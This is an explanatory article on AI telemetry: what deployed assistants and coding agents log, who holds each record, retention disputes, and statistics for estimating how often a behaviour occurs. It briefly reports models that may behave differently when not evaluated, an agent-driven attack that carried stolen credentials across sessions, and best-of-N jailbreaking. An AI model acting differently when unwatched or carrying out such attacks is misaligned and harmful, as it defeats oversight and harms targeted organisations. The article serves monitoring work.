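# Collecting and verifying data on how deployed AI systems are used and behave

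## What telemetry from a deployed AI system is

Telemetry is the set of records that a system in use automatically produces about its inputs, outputs, actions and operation. A website that logs each page request produces telemetry, and so does a chat assistant that logs how long each answer took. Companies collect it to find faults, bill customers, catch abuse, and learn how people use AI models and how the models behave. The company collecting it may be the developer, which builds the model, or the deployer, which offers it to users in a product. These can be different firms, as when a bank runs its help desk on a model it rents.

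Most telemetry comes from passive collection, in which the system records whatever use occurs and nobody chooses the users or assigns them tasks. This produces many records at low cost, but the analyst cannot control what they contain.

### One task, event by event

Coding agents make a convenient example because they leave so many records. An AI agent is a model equipped with tools that let it act, for instance by running commands or editing files. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a coding agent, Claude Code, and lists in its documentation the events that a business customer can export to a server of its own. Suppose a programmer at such a business asks Claude Code to find out why a payment test fails and to fix it. The log then fills up roughly like this:

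1. **The request.** An event marks the prompt, with its time and length.
2. **The model calls.** Claude Code sends the prompt and its context to the model, often several times in one task. Each call gets an event with the model's name, the duration, the estimated cost and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) in and out.
3. **The tool calls.** The model requests a tool, say to open a file or run the test. One event shows whether the call got permission, and whether a standing rule or the programmer gave it. If the call goes ahead, another event gives its duration, its success or failure and the size of its output.
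4. **The result.** Counters go up for lines of code added or removed and for commits, which are saved changes in the project's history.
5. **The reaction.** The programmer may refuse a tool call, interrupt the agent, type a correction or answer a pop-up question about how the session is going.

The original prompt's identifier links the events that follow until the next prompt. The linked record of all steps in one task is called a trace. Claude Code redacts the text of prompts and answers and the details of commands from the export unless someone switches them on. The employer may therefore learn that a command ran for four seconds and failed, but not which command it was.

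### Who can see what

The payment fix leaves records in several places, and no party holds all of them. The table shows who usually holds each record when an assistant or agent runs as a service, though contracts and settings change individual entries.

| Kind of data | Developer | Deployer | Cloud host | User | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational figures (time, tokens, cost, errors) | Yes on its own platform, less through a cloud host | Yes, if it collects them | Yes, for the machines it runs | Some | Published totals |
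| Content (prompts, files, answers) | Passes through its servers if it runs the model | Yes, if it logs text | Passes through its servers if it runs the model | Yes | What someone shares or publishes |
| Actions (tool calls, permissions, results) | Whole sessions in its own products, otherwise often single calls | Whole traces | Single calls at most | Mostly | Public effects, such as a public commit |
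| Feedback (ratings, corrections, interruptions) | In its own products | In its own products | Rarely | Their own | Public complaints |
| Later outcomes (whether the fix held) | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Often | Sometimes |

Anthropic both develops and deploys Claude Code, and it receives several streams of data from the tool. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that prompts and outputs go to the company's servers because the model runs there. The standard retention period for business customers is 30 days, unless they have zero data retention, a contract setting under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them, apart from stated exceptions. Claude Code also sends Anthropic operational metrics, which exclude code and file paths and are off by default for customers who reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. When a user answers the pop-up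 question, Anthropic receives only the rating, unless the user agrees to a separate request to share the transcript. Claude Code also stores the session transcript in plain text on the programmer's own computer, for 30 days by default, and this may well be the fullest record of the task.

A model's developer sees less when another company builds the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company could follow whole sessions in its own agent, Claude Code. On its public API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model, it had no reliable way to group requests into sessions and had to study tool calls one at a time. It could not tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed the agent's work. The deployer can often see these things. For example, a company that builds on Anthropic's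 agent software kit can send metrics, events and traces to its own collector.

Cloud hosts may learn a good deal without reading any content. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that network traffic reveals customers' behaviour and that power draw reveals training schedules and model sizes. Operational figures are therefore also information about people and businesses, even though they look harmless.

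Data on later outcomes is the scarcest kind. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions but had no data on whether anyone went on to use the code or threw it away. It relied on signs within the session, such as passing tests, commits and explicit confirmation from the user. These are reasonable proxies, but a fix that passes its test can still break a payment system days later.

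### Why tests before release do not suffice

Developers test models before release, but those tests don't settle how a model will behave in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Testers mostly work in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real users and software. The same input can produce different outputs, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing may still appear in use. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, and may behave differently when they are not.

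Tests also don't measure how much freedom people give a system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic compared this estimate with usage records from Claude Code, where the median turn (the time from when the agent starts work to when it stops) lasted about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's estimate measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, while the usage figures measure how long the agent ran. Laboratory tests could not have produced the usage figures, but they are still needed to look for dangerous behaviour before it occurs in deployment.

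### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues wrote their report, AI 800-4, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They began with 23 papers, held three online workshops in April and May 2025, and followed citations and suggestions until they had 87 papers. The workshops drew 33 federal staff, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting of the NIST AI Consortium. Those numbers add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. The report is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but weaker evidence of how common each problem is, because the team did not measure any monitoring system itself.

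The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
- **Operational:** does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to people?
- **Security:** where is it open to attack and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws, standards and rules?
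- **Large-scale impacts:** what wide effects does it have, and does it promote human flourishing?

Telemetry is more useful for some of these questions than for others. Response times and error counts can be used to answer much of the operational question directly, but a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any single record.

Participants complained that there were no standards for what to measure or how to measure it. Even public databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria, and two companies that publish a rate of "misuse" may have counted different things. Participants also described poor information sharing. A developer does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it learns. Deployers have reasons not to share, because much of the information is proprietary and disclosing it can create legal risk.

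Sharing more logs can conflict with privacy. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even with names removed, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help a third party identify the user. One attempt to ease this conflict is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's records can change the probability of any published result. Some participants thought that organisations were underusing even the telemetry they already had.

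### Experiments, surveys and incident reports

Passive records are much better at showing what happened than why. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) gives a small example in which the deployer, TVS SCS UK, monitored its in-house assistant from March to June 2025. The company logged more than 500 prompts in the first two months and more than 250 in the next two, which it took as continued use. These figures could equally reflect the novelty wearing off, and a count of prompts cannot show which explanation is right.

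In an experiment, the company intervenes, for example by giving a new permission screen to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves. Because the groups are random, a difference beyond chance variation is probably due to the screen. Without random assignment, the cause of a difference is harder to identify. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions. Growing trust could explain the increase, but so could the default setting, which requires manual approval. Anthropic notes that some users may simply have got round to changing it. People who like to delegate may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

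Surveys can measure intentions and satisfaction, which logs capture only indirectly, but the results depend on who replies. One NIST workshop participant expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys or that only unhappy users would answer. The session rating in Claude Code is a borderline case because it is a survey question whose answers arrive with the telemetry. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a harm and reporting it, and workshop participants thought that existing collections rely heavily on incidents that make the news.

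Unlike logs, reports can come from people who never used the system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes schemes that gather many personal reports and look for patterns. In one example, a nonprofit collects claims of discrimination from a bank's loan applicants to see whether some group is harmed at a higher rate. The applicants are not the system's users, and the bank's telemetry may not record how the decision affected them. According to the paper, there was no known public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

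*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides post-release information into model integration and usage data, application-level usage data, and impact and incident data. Telemetry supplies much of the usage data, but evidence of impact mostly has to come from other sources.

### Population, frame and unit

The target population of a claim is all the use that the claim covers. For "people mostly use agents for programming", that is all use of agents, from every developer. An analyst can sample only from the records available, which are called the sampling frame. In Anthropic's autonomy study, the frame was traffic to Anthropic's own models, so the sample could not include agents built on other companies' models.

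The analyst must also choose a unit of analysis, such as a message, a conversation, a user or a task. The same activity can produce different results depending on the unit. For its API figures, Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual tool calls, and nearly half were for software engineering. The company acknowledges that sampling by call over-represents work that needs many calls. If two agents each complete 1,000 tasks, one fixing code at 100 calls per task and the other sending reminders at 5, the code fixer does half of the tasks but makes 95% of the calls (100,000 of 105,000).

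Rare events shift in the other direction. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the tool calls to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If these calls were distributed at random, a task of 50 calls would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.992⁵⁰) of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of task, which would lower the figure, but "0.8% of actions" and "a third of tasks" could describe the same agent. Counting people gives a different result again. The 400,000 sessions in Anthropic's expertise study came from about 235,000 people, so an average over sessions gives more weight to people with more sessions.

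### Three questions for any claim

No analysis can include behaviour that left no record. The payment fix may leave a full trace, a row of durations with the text removed, or nothing the developer can consult later.

Telemetry records may not represent all the use that a claim covers. The expertise study left out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person taking turns with it. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity, so the study's findings may be sound for interactive sessions but misleading about coding agents in general.

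Anthropic's figures rest on logs that it holds and labels that Claude assigned. In the autonomy study, privacy constraints kept even the company's own researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Outside assessors could repeat such an analysis if they had access, but they would also need some assurance that the records were complete and unaltered.

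## What is recorded and what is missing

Suppose a bank runs its help desk on a rented model, and a customer opens the bank's phone app to ask why a shop charged her twice. The app sends her message to the bank's server, along with a token that identifies her login. The server adds her earlier messages, the bank's instructions to the model and a list of tools the model may use, and sends all of it to the model's developer. The developer's server screens the request with safety classifiers, programs that label text by type of risk, and runs the model. The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search of her card payments.

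After the exchange, at least two companies hold records of it. The bank's software has written a trace, and the developer has its own logs. Both cover the same model calls, but they contain different details and are deleted on different dates.

### A trace and its spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes shared formats for telemetry, so that monitoring tools from different companies can read the same records. In its format, a trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, with a start time, an end time, the trace's identifier and usually a pointer to the span that triggered it. The customer's question might produce the four spans below (the figures are invented).

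| Span | Start | Duration | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run (parent of the other three) | 0.0 s | 6.0 s | Conversation identifier |
| First model call | 0.2 s | 1.8 s | 1,200 tokens in, 40 out, stopped to request a tool |
| Tool run | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | Name of the tool, no error |
| Second model call | 2.7 s | 3.2 s | 1,650 tokens in, 120 out, stopped at the end of the answer |

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the bank's server resends the whole exchange with the second call. That call's 1,650 input tokens are the original 1,200, the 40 the model produced and 410 from the payment search. Adding up the two calls gives 2,850 input tokens, although the second call alone contains all the text. Token counts therefore exaggerate the size of tasks with many steps.

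OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields that software should fill in for a model call.

| Item | What the format provides | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Conversation and response identifiers | Conversation if available, response recommended |
| Timestamps | Start and end of each span | Yes |
| Model version | The model requested and the model that answered | Requested if available, answering recommended |
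| Token counts | Input, output and cached tokens | Recommended |
| Content | Messages and the deployer's instructions | No, someone must switch it on |
| Tool calls | A type of operation for running a tool, with arguments and results inside the messages | The operation yes, the message text no |
| Safety labels | No dedicated field | No |
| Deletion date | No field | No |

The only fields required for every call are the type of operation and the provider's name, and the name can be wrong. Many hosting companies accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API while running other developers' models, so the recorded name is a best guess. Separate fields record the model requested and the model that responded, and these can differ. A request for "gpt-4" may be answered by a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". If the software records only the request, an analyst who notices a change in behaviour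 can't tell whether the model changed too.

OpenTelemetry does not record message content by default and warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive personal data. A bank that wants the text can add it to the spans or use the opt-in event in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, which can store inputs and outputs separately from the trace. Storing the text separately could let engineers study delays and errors without access to what customers wrote.

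Many companies keep only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that may guide which traces to keep and that software should supply when a call's span begins: the operation, the provider, the requested model, the server address, and the server port. Nobody knows at that point whether the call will fail or how long the answer will be, so a system that decides then cannot give failed calls a higher chance of being kept.

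OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI still have the status "Development", and software built on an older version should keep using that version unless someone opts in to the new one. Two companies can both use OpenTelemetry and still produce records that do not match. For example, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on the forum of the software company Vercel, reports that Vercel's AI development kit stored messages under its own field names, so outside monitoring tools could not extract them without an adapter.

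### The developer's copy

The developer may have the safety labels that are missing from the bank's trace. OpenAI's API documentation describes abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

OpenAI may store a second copy of the same text, as "application state", so that a feature can work. By default, it stores responses for at least 30 days if the bank uses the Responses endpoint, a common route for requests to OpenAI's models, and it keeps content from the Conversations endpoint until somebody deletes it. The bank's trace, the abuse log and the application state can therefore each have a different deletion date for the same question about a double charge.

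### Why agents are harder to record

The help-desk trace is tidy because the task takes six seconds and the bank controls every step except the model. Agents often work for much longer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer, that take on continuing responsibilities across the apps a user connects. Such work may have no clear end, which makes it hard to decide where one trace should stop. If log entries are deleted after 30 days, the records from the first half of a two-month job will be gone by the time the job is finished.

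Agents also hand work to other agents. A single trace covers all of that work only if each program passes the trace's identifier to the next. If a sub-agent starts without the identifier, its spans look like a separate, unrelated task. The conversation identifier can't always be used to connect them, because software only has to record it when it is available. A deployer that manages the chat history itself may have to add one.

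Malicious users can spread an operation across several sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one such operation, documented by Anthropic, against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. An analyst who looked at one session would have seen only part of the operation.

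A task can also involve several companies. An agent may plan with one developer's model, write code with another's and fetch documents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Each developer then sees only the calls to its own model. According to OpenAI's documentation, remote MCP servers are third-party services and keep data under their own policies. Newer conventions may help link these records, but only if every company involved adopts them. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, reports that these conventions now cover agents' planning and how trace identifiers are passed through MCP. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the open difficulties of monitoring.

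Even a complete trace covers only what passes through the agent's software. To learn what an email or a payment led to, an analyst has to match the trace with records in other people's systems, usually by time and account, and may have no right to see those records.

### Where the developer loses sight of use

The problems described so far concern recorded traffic. Developers get much less data about large parts of AI use, for reasons that vary from case to case.

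| Kind of use | What the developer still sees |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Account, billing and usage figures, some safety signals, and content under stated exceptions |
| Business accounts | Content for as long as the customer's settings keep it, within the limits of the contract |
| Cloud resale | Usage figures that the cloud company passes on, and often no stored content |
| Deployers' own applications | Model calls, but rarely the end user, the screen or the outcome |
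| On-device use | Nothing, unless the software sends reports back |
| Downloaded open-weight models | Downloads at most |
| Deleted and temporary chats | Content until deletion, and any totals calculated before then |
| Staff on personal accounts | The conversation, but no reliable sign that it was work for a particular employer |

Business customers often decide how long their chat records are kept. According to OpenAI's response to the New York Times's demands for user data, administrators set the retention period in ChatGPT Enterprise, while each user decides in ChatGPT Team. OpenAI removes deleted conversations from both products, and unsaved conversations from ChatGPT Team, within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Researchers who study chats from several months ago will therefore mostly find those that users chose to keep, though a sample of this week's chats may include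 some that users have deleted.

When a cloud company resells a model, it may hold the content instead of the developer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that retained data stays with Amazon when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and with Google when they use Google's Agent Platform. But Amazon's customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself, so knowing the seller is not enough to tell who holds the data. For OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, a Microsoft employee wrote on the company's support forum that Azure kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not access them (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). A forum answer is weaker evidence than a contract, and this one may be out of date.

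When people use a model through a deployer's own application, the model's developer can't see who they are. The developer of the bank's model may receive the full question about the double charge, yet not know whether the customer is the same person who called yesterday.

A model that runs on the customer's phone doesn't need the developer's server. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on private machines. The number of downloads is a poor substitute for usage data, because one download could serve a million people and a thousand could come from automated tests.

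Work done through personal AI accounts is missing mainly from the employer's records. If a bank clerk pastes a customer's letter into a private ChatGPT account, OpenAI receives the conversation under its consumer terms, but the bank has no log of it. A study of the bank's official assistant would miss this use, and a study of consumer accounts might classify it as personal.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much traffic falls into any of these gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no figures in their 2026 announcements about zero data retention, though each presumably knows the figure for its own platform. Anthropic discussed its retention policy with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemic. This suggests that the issue concerns many large buyers, but it doesn't show how much traffic they send. Without knowing the share of traffic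 in each gap, an analyst can't calculate how far the missing use might shift an estimate for all use.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Zero data retention covers only certain content and features. OpenAI grants it to approved API customers. The setting keeps their prompts and responses out of the abuse monitoring logs and prevents the Responses endpoint from storing answers for later retrieval. OpenAI still collects account data, usage statistics and billing information, so it can learn how much a customer uses its models, but mostly not what for. According to OpenAI's help pages, administrative audit logs, which record events such as a new user or a changed setting, also continue.

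OpenAI may keep content from its agents, conversations, files and batch endpoints even when the customer has the zero data retention setting. A customer that moves from simple model calls to OpenAI's hosted agents may therefore leave more content with the company without changing its privacy settings. Prompt caching, which saves the model from processing the same text twice, may also leave encrypted data on the machines for up to 24 hours.

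Google sets other conditions. Business Standard reports that Google Cloud can store certain queries derived from a prompt for up to three days when the model uses Google Search. When the model uses Google Maps, Google can keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Published figures for the "share of traffic under zero retention" would be hard to compare between companies, because each company would count something slightly different.

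### The retention dispute of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Organisations that wanted to use Claude Fable 5, or the restricted Claude Mythos 5, had to accept 30-day storage of their prompts and outputs. The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention, whether they bought access directly or through a cloud company. Anthropic explains that it changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept.

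Anthropic's reason for retaining conversations was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and data extortion can also consist of steps that look harmless individually. Anthropic promised that staff could not read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could do so through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log would record each access.

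Anthropic knew that customers would object to the policy. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the company called the policy a real risk to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirmed on 19 August that eligible API customers would keep the option of zero data retention. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across interactions. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. But OpenAI argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve. It proposed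 to look for patterns across interactions with Private Safety Processing, an automated system that keeps the content away from its staff.

Anthropic's own customers raised similar objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that a new "trusted data vendor" creates a lot of work for an enterprise, which must notify its customers and update contracts. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see legally privileged material or drug-safety reports. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) adds that the policy had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data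 retention.

The argument for comparing requests is convincing, since a system that deletes each request immediately cannot detect a pattern spread over several sessions. The argument for keeping them for 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never explained why detection needs that period. An attacker who knows the limit could wait until it has passed. Neither company's announcement gives the number of attacks the company found only by comparing stored requests, so outsiders cannot weigh the security gained against the privacy lost.

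The data retention requirement still exists, despite the title of Willing's article. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (24 November 2026 version) requires data from three versions each of Fable and Mythos to be kept for at least 30 days by default, on every platform. Anthropic may keep data longer for a safety investigation or a legal duty. Eligible customers can still get temporary zero data retention for the Fable models in internal business applications, but Anthropic can modify or withdraw this offer. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the new safeguards, which entered public beta that week, keep the 30-day period but change who holds the data.

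OpenAI may also make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after written notice, according to the 6 November version of its documentation. Under one replacement arrangement, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under the other, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, but only where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

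OpenAI makes a standing exception to zero data retention for suspected child sexual abuse material. It scans the images and files that customers upload, and if a classifier detects a possible case, it keeps the image for manual review. Its stated reason is that the law requires it to report apparent abuse material. The exception does not extend to the rest of the customer's prompts and responses.

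## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Suppose a developer has records of last month's 10 million conversations and wants to know the prevalence of dangerous medical advice, meaning the share of conversations that contain it. There are too many conversations for staff to read, so they read a sample, have a model label the records, or do both. A different sample would have given a different count, but this chance error shrinks as the sample grows. A model that mislabels one conversation in a thousand will keep doing so however many it processes. When the behaviour is rare, either kind of error can be larger than the prevalence.

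### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. If staff read 20,000 of 10 million conversations and find 6 bad cases, they multiply by 500 and estimate 3,000 bad cases in total. This estimate is imprecise, since another random sample of 20,000 could easily contain 3 bad cases or 10.

Most developers already run a classifier that flags suspicious conversations. Staff can use it to draw a stratified sample, which means dividing the conversations into groups and sampling each at its own rate. The figures below are invented.

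| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Conversations read | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Weight | 10 | 1,000 |
| Bad cases found | 200 | 1 |
| Estimated bad cases | 2,000 | 1,000 |

A record's weight is the number of conversations it stands for, calculated as one divided by its inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the sample. Suppose a sample of 19,900 records, drawn from 10 million conversations, contains 200 bad cases with a weight of 10 and one with a weight of 1,000. The estimate is then 200 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 3,000 bad cases, or 0.03% of all conversations. An analyst who forgot the weights would divide 201 by 19,900 and report 1%, more than 30 times the weighted estimate.

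The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of chance. For a small count, it is roughly the square root of the count, multiplied by the weight. The flagged group contributes about 140 (√200 × 10) and the unflagged group 1,000 (√1 × 1,000). Errors from separate groups combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 1,000 in total, nearly all of it from the single unflagged case. If staff had missed that conversation, they would have estimated 2,000, and if they had found one more like it, 4,000. An exact calculation for a count of one gives a 95% range for the total of very roughly 2,000 to 7,600.

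Reading more flagged conversations would barely help. If staff read the same number overall but chose 2,500 flagged and 17,400 unflagged ones, the standard error would fall to about 800. A simple random sample of that size would have a standard error of about 1,200, so the design in the table makes the estimated total only modestly more precise. But it gives the developer 201 bad cases to study, compared with about six from a random sample.

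### Sampling by risk score

An analyst can also give every record its own inclusion probability instead of using two groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that no item has a zero chance, because weighting cannot correct for records that could never have been sampled.

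A model then labels the selected items, and the analysis weights each one according to its probability of selection. In production, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders cannot check the results directly, but the team published a simulation with invented data.

In the simulation, using the risk score narrowed the 95% confidence interval by about 46%. (If analysts repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.) Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about a further 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than the plain score did, because the selection probabilities became so extreme. A violating item with a low score then has almost no chance of being selected, and if one is, its very large weight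 dominates the estimate.

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest check for this problem using the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. At the fourth power, it fell to about 1% of the real sample size, so 10,000 labels were equivalent to about 100. This measure can be too low for rare behaviours. In the flagged and unflagged example, it is about 10,100 for 19,900 readings, even though that design did better than a simple random sample. The team therefore also tracks the number of violating items found.

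Making the simulated risk score worse at separating good items from bad widened the interval by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. The weights correct for whatever probabilities the system used, as long as it recorded them.

### Sampling at the start or end of a trace

Agents complicate sampling because one task produces many records. A system can decide either when a task begins or after it ends whether to keep its trace.

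Deciding at the start whether to keep a trace uses few resources. The system draws a random number and passes the decision along with the trace's identifier, so that every program handling the task keeps or drops the same trace. If three programs each kept a random 10% independently, only one trace in a thousand would be complete. But a system that decides this early cannot keep a larger share of the tasks that fail, because their outcomes are not yet known.

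Waiting until a task ends to decide whether to keep its trace makes that possible, but the system has to hold every trace until then. This is easy for a six-second help-desk question but hard for an agent that works for weeks. In practice, the system may have to decide after a time limit, before the most interesting part of the task has happened.

Sampling at the end also makes the weights essential. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 tasks fail, and the system keeps every failure and 1% of the rest. It stores 2,000 failures and 980 successes, so counting the stored traces gives a failure rate of 67%. Giving each success a weight of 100 restores the true rate of 2%. This correction is possible only if the system stored each trace's inclusion probability, or at least the sampling rule in force that day.

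### Many conversations from one user

A person who asks for dangerous medical advice once is likely to ask again. A hundred conversations from that person therefore give less information about how common the behaviour is than one conversation from each of a hundred people.

Correlation between conversations from the same user reduces the effective sample size. If each user contributes *m* conversations with correlation *ρ*, the effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For example, 10,000 conversations from 1,000 users, ten each, are equivalent to about 2,700 independent conversations if the correlation is 0.3, and to only 1,000 if it is 1. An analyst who treated all 10,000 as independent would report a confidence interval that was much too narrow.

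One remedy is to resample by user. The analyst draws users at random from the data, with repeats allowed, keeps all of each drawn user's conversations, and recalculates the estimate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the estimate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this method to scientific peer reviews, where a model had judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. It resampled the 82 papers under review, rather than users, 10,000 times because pairs from the same paper are not independent.

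### When the sample contains no cases

A behaviour may occur even if a sample contains no cases of it. If it occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a random sample of *n* conversations contains no cases, the upper limit on the prevalence is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three.

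If staff find no cases in 100,000 conversations, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or 300 cases among the month's 10 million conversations. The rule gives a higher upper limit for the stratified sample. If staff had found no bad cases in the 9,900 unflagged conversations, up to about 3,000 could have remained among the 9.9 million that the classifier did not flag.

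The rule holds only if the conversations are independent and the reader recognises every case. If 20,000 users supplied the 100,000 conversations and each user's conversations were all alike, the limit would be about 3 in 20,000 users. If the reader misses half the cases, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000 conversations.

### When a model does the labelling

Using a model to label data makes much larger samples affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that it cut costs at Pinterest by a factor of more than ten compared with human review alone. But the estimate then also depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged).

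Consider a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, applied to a million conversations with a true prevalence of 0.05%.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 450 | about 1,000 | about 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | about 998,500 | about 998,550 |

The classifier flags about 0.145% of conversations, nearly three times the true prevalence of 0.05%, and only 450 of its 1,450 flags (31%) are correct. It misclassifies a small share of conversations, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 2,000 to 1, so even a low error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

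Epidemiologists met this problem long ago with screening tests, and Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published a correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for models that act as judges. The flags consist of true cases that the classifier caught and harmless cases that it flagged wrongly:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

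Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00045 / 0.899, which recovers the true 0.05%.

The correction works only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose the developer believes it is 99.9% when it is actually 99.85%. The classifier flags about 0.195% of conversations, and the formula gives a prevalence of about 0.106%, double the true figure, because the error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity adds about the same amount to the estimate.

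Underestimating the classifier's specificity can make the estimated prevalence negative. This happens, for example, if the classifier flags 0.145% of cases and the developer wrongly believes that its specificity is 99.85%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. Such a zero means only that the classifier flagged no more cases than the assumed false alarm rate would produce, which is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

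Errors in sensitivity change the estimate less. If the true sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected figure would fall from 0.05% to about 0.044%. The Pinterest team therefore chooses its labelling instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. It also treats sudden rises in measured prevalence as suspect until someone has checked the labels.

To estimate the specificity to within about 0.05 percentage points, people would need to label around 16,000 harmless conversations. The AI reviewers study had 94 dissimilar pairs, and the model labelled 91 of them correctly. That sample may be large enough where similar pairs are common, but it would be useless for estimating the frequency of a behaviour found in one conversation in 2,000.

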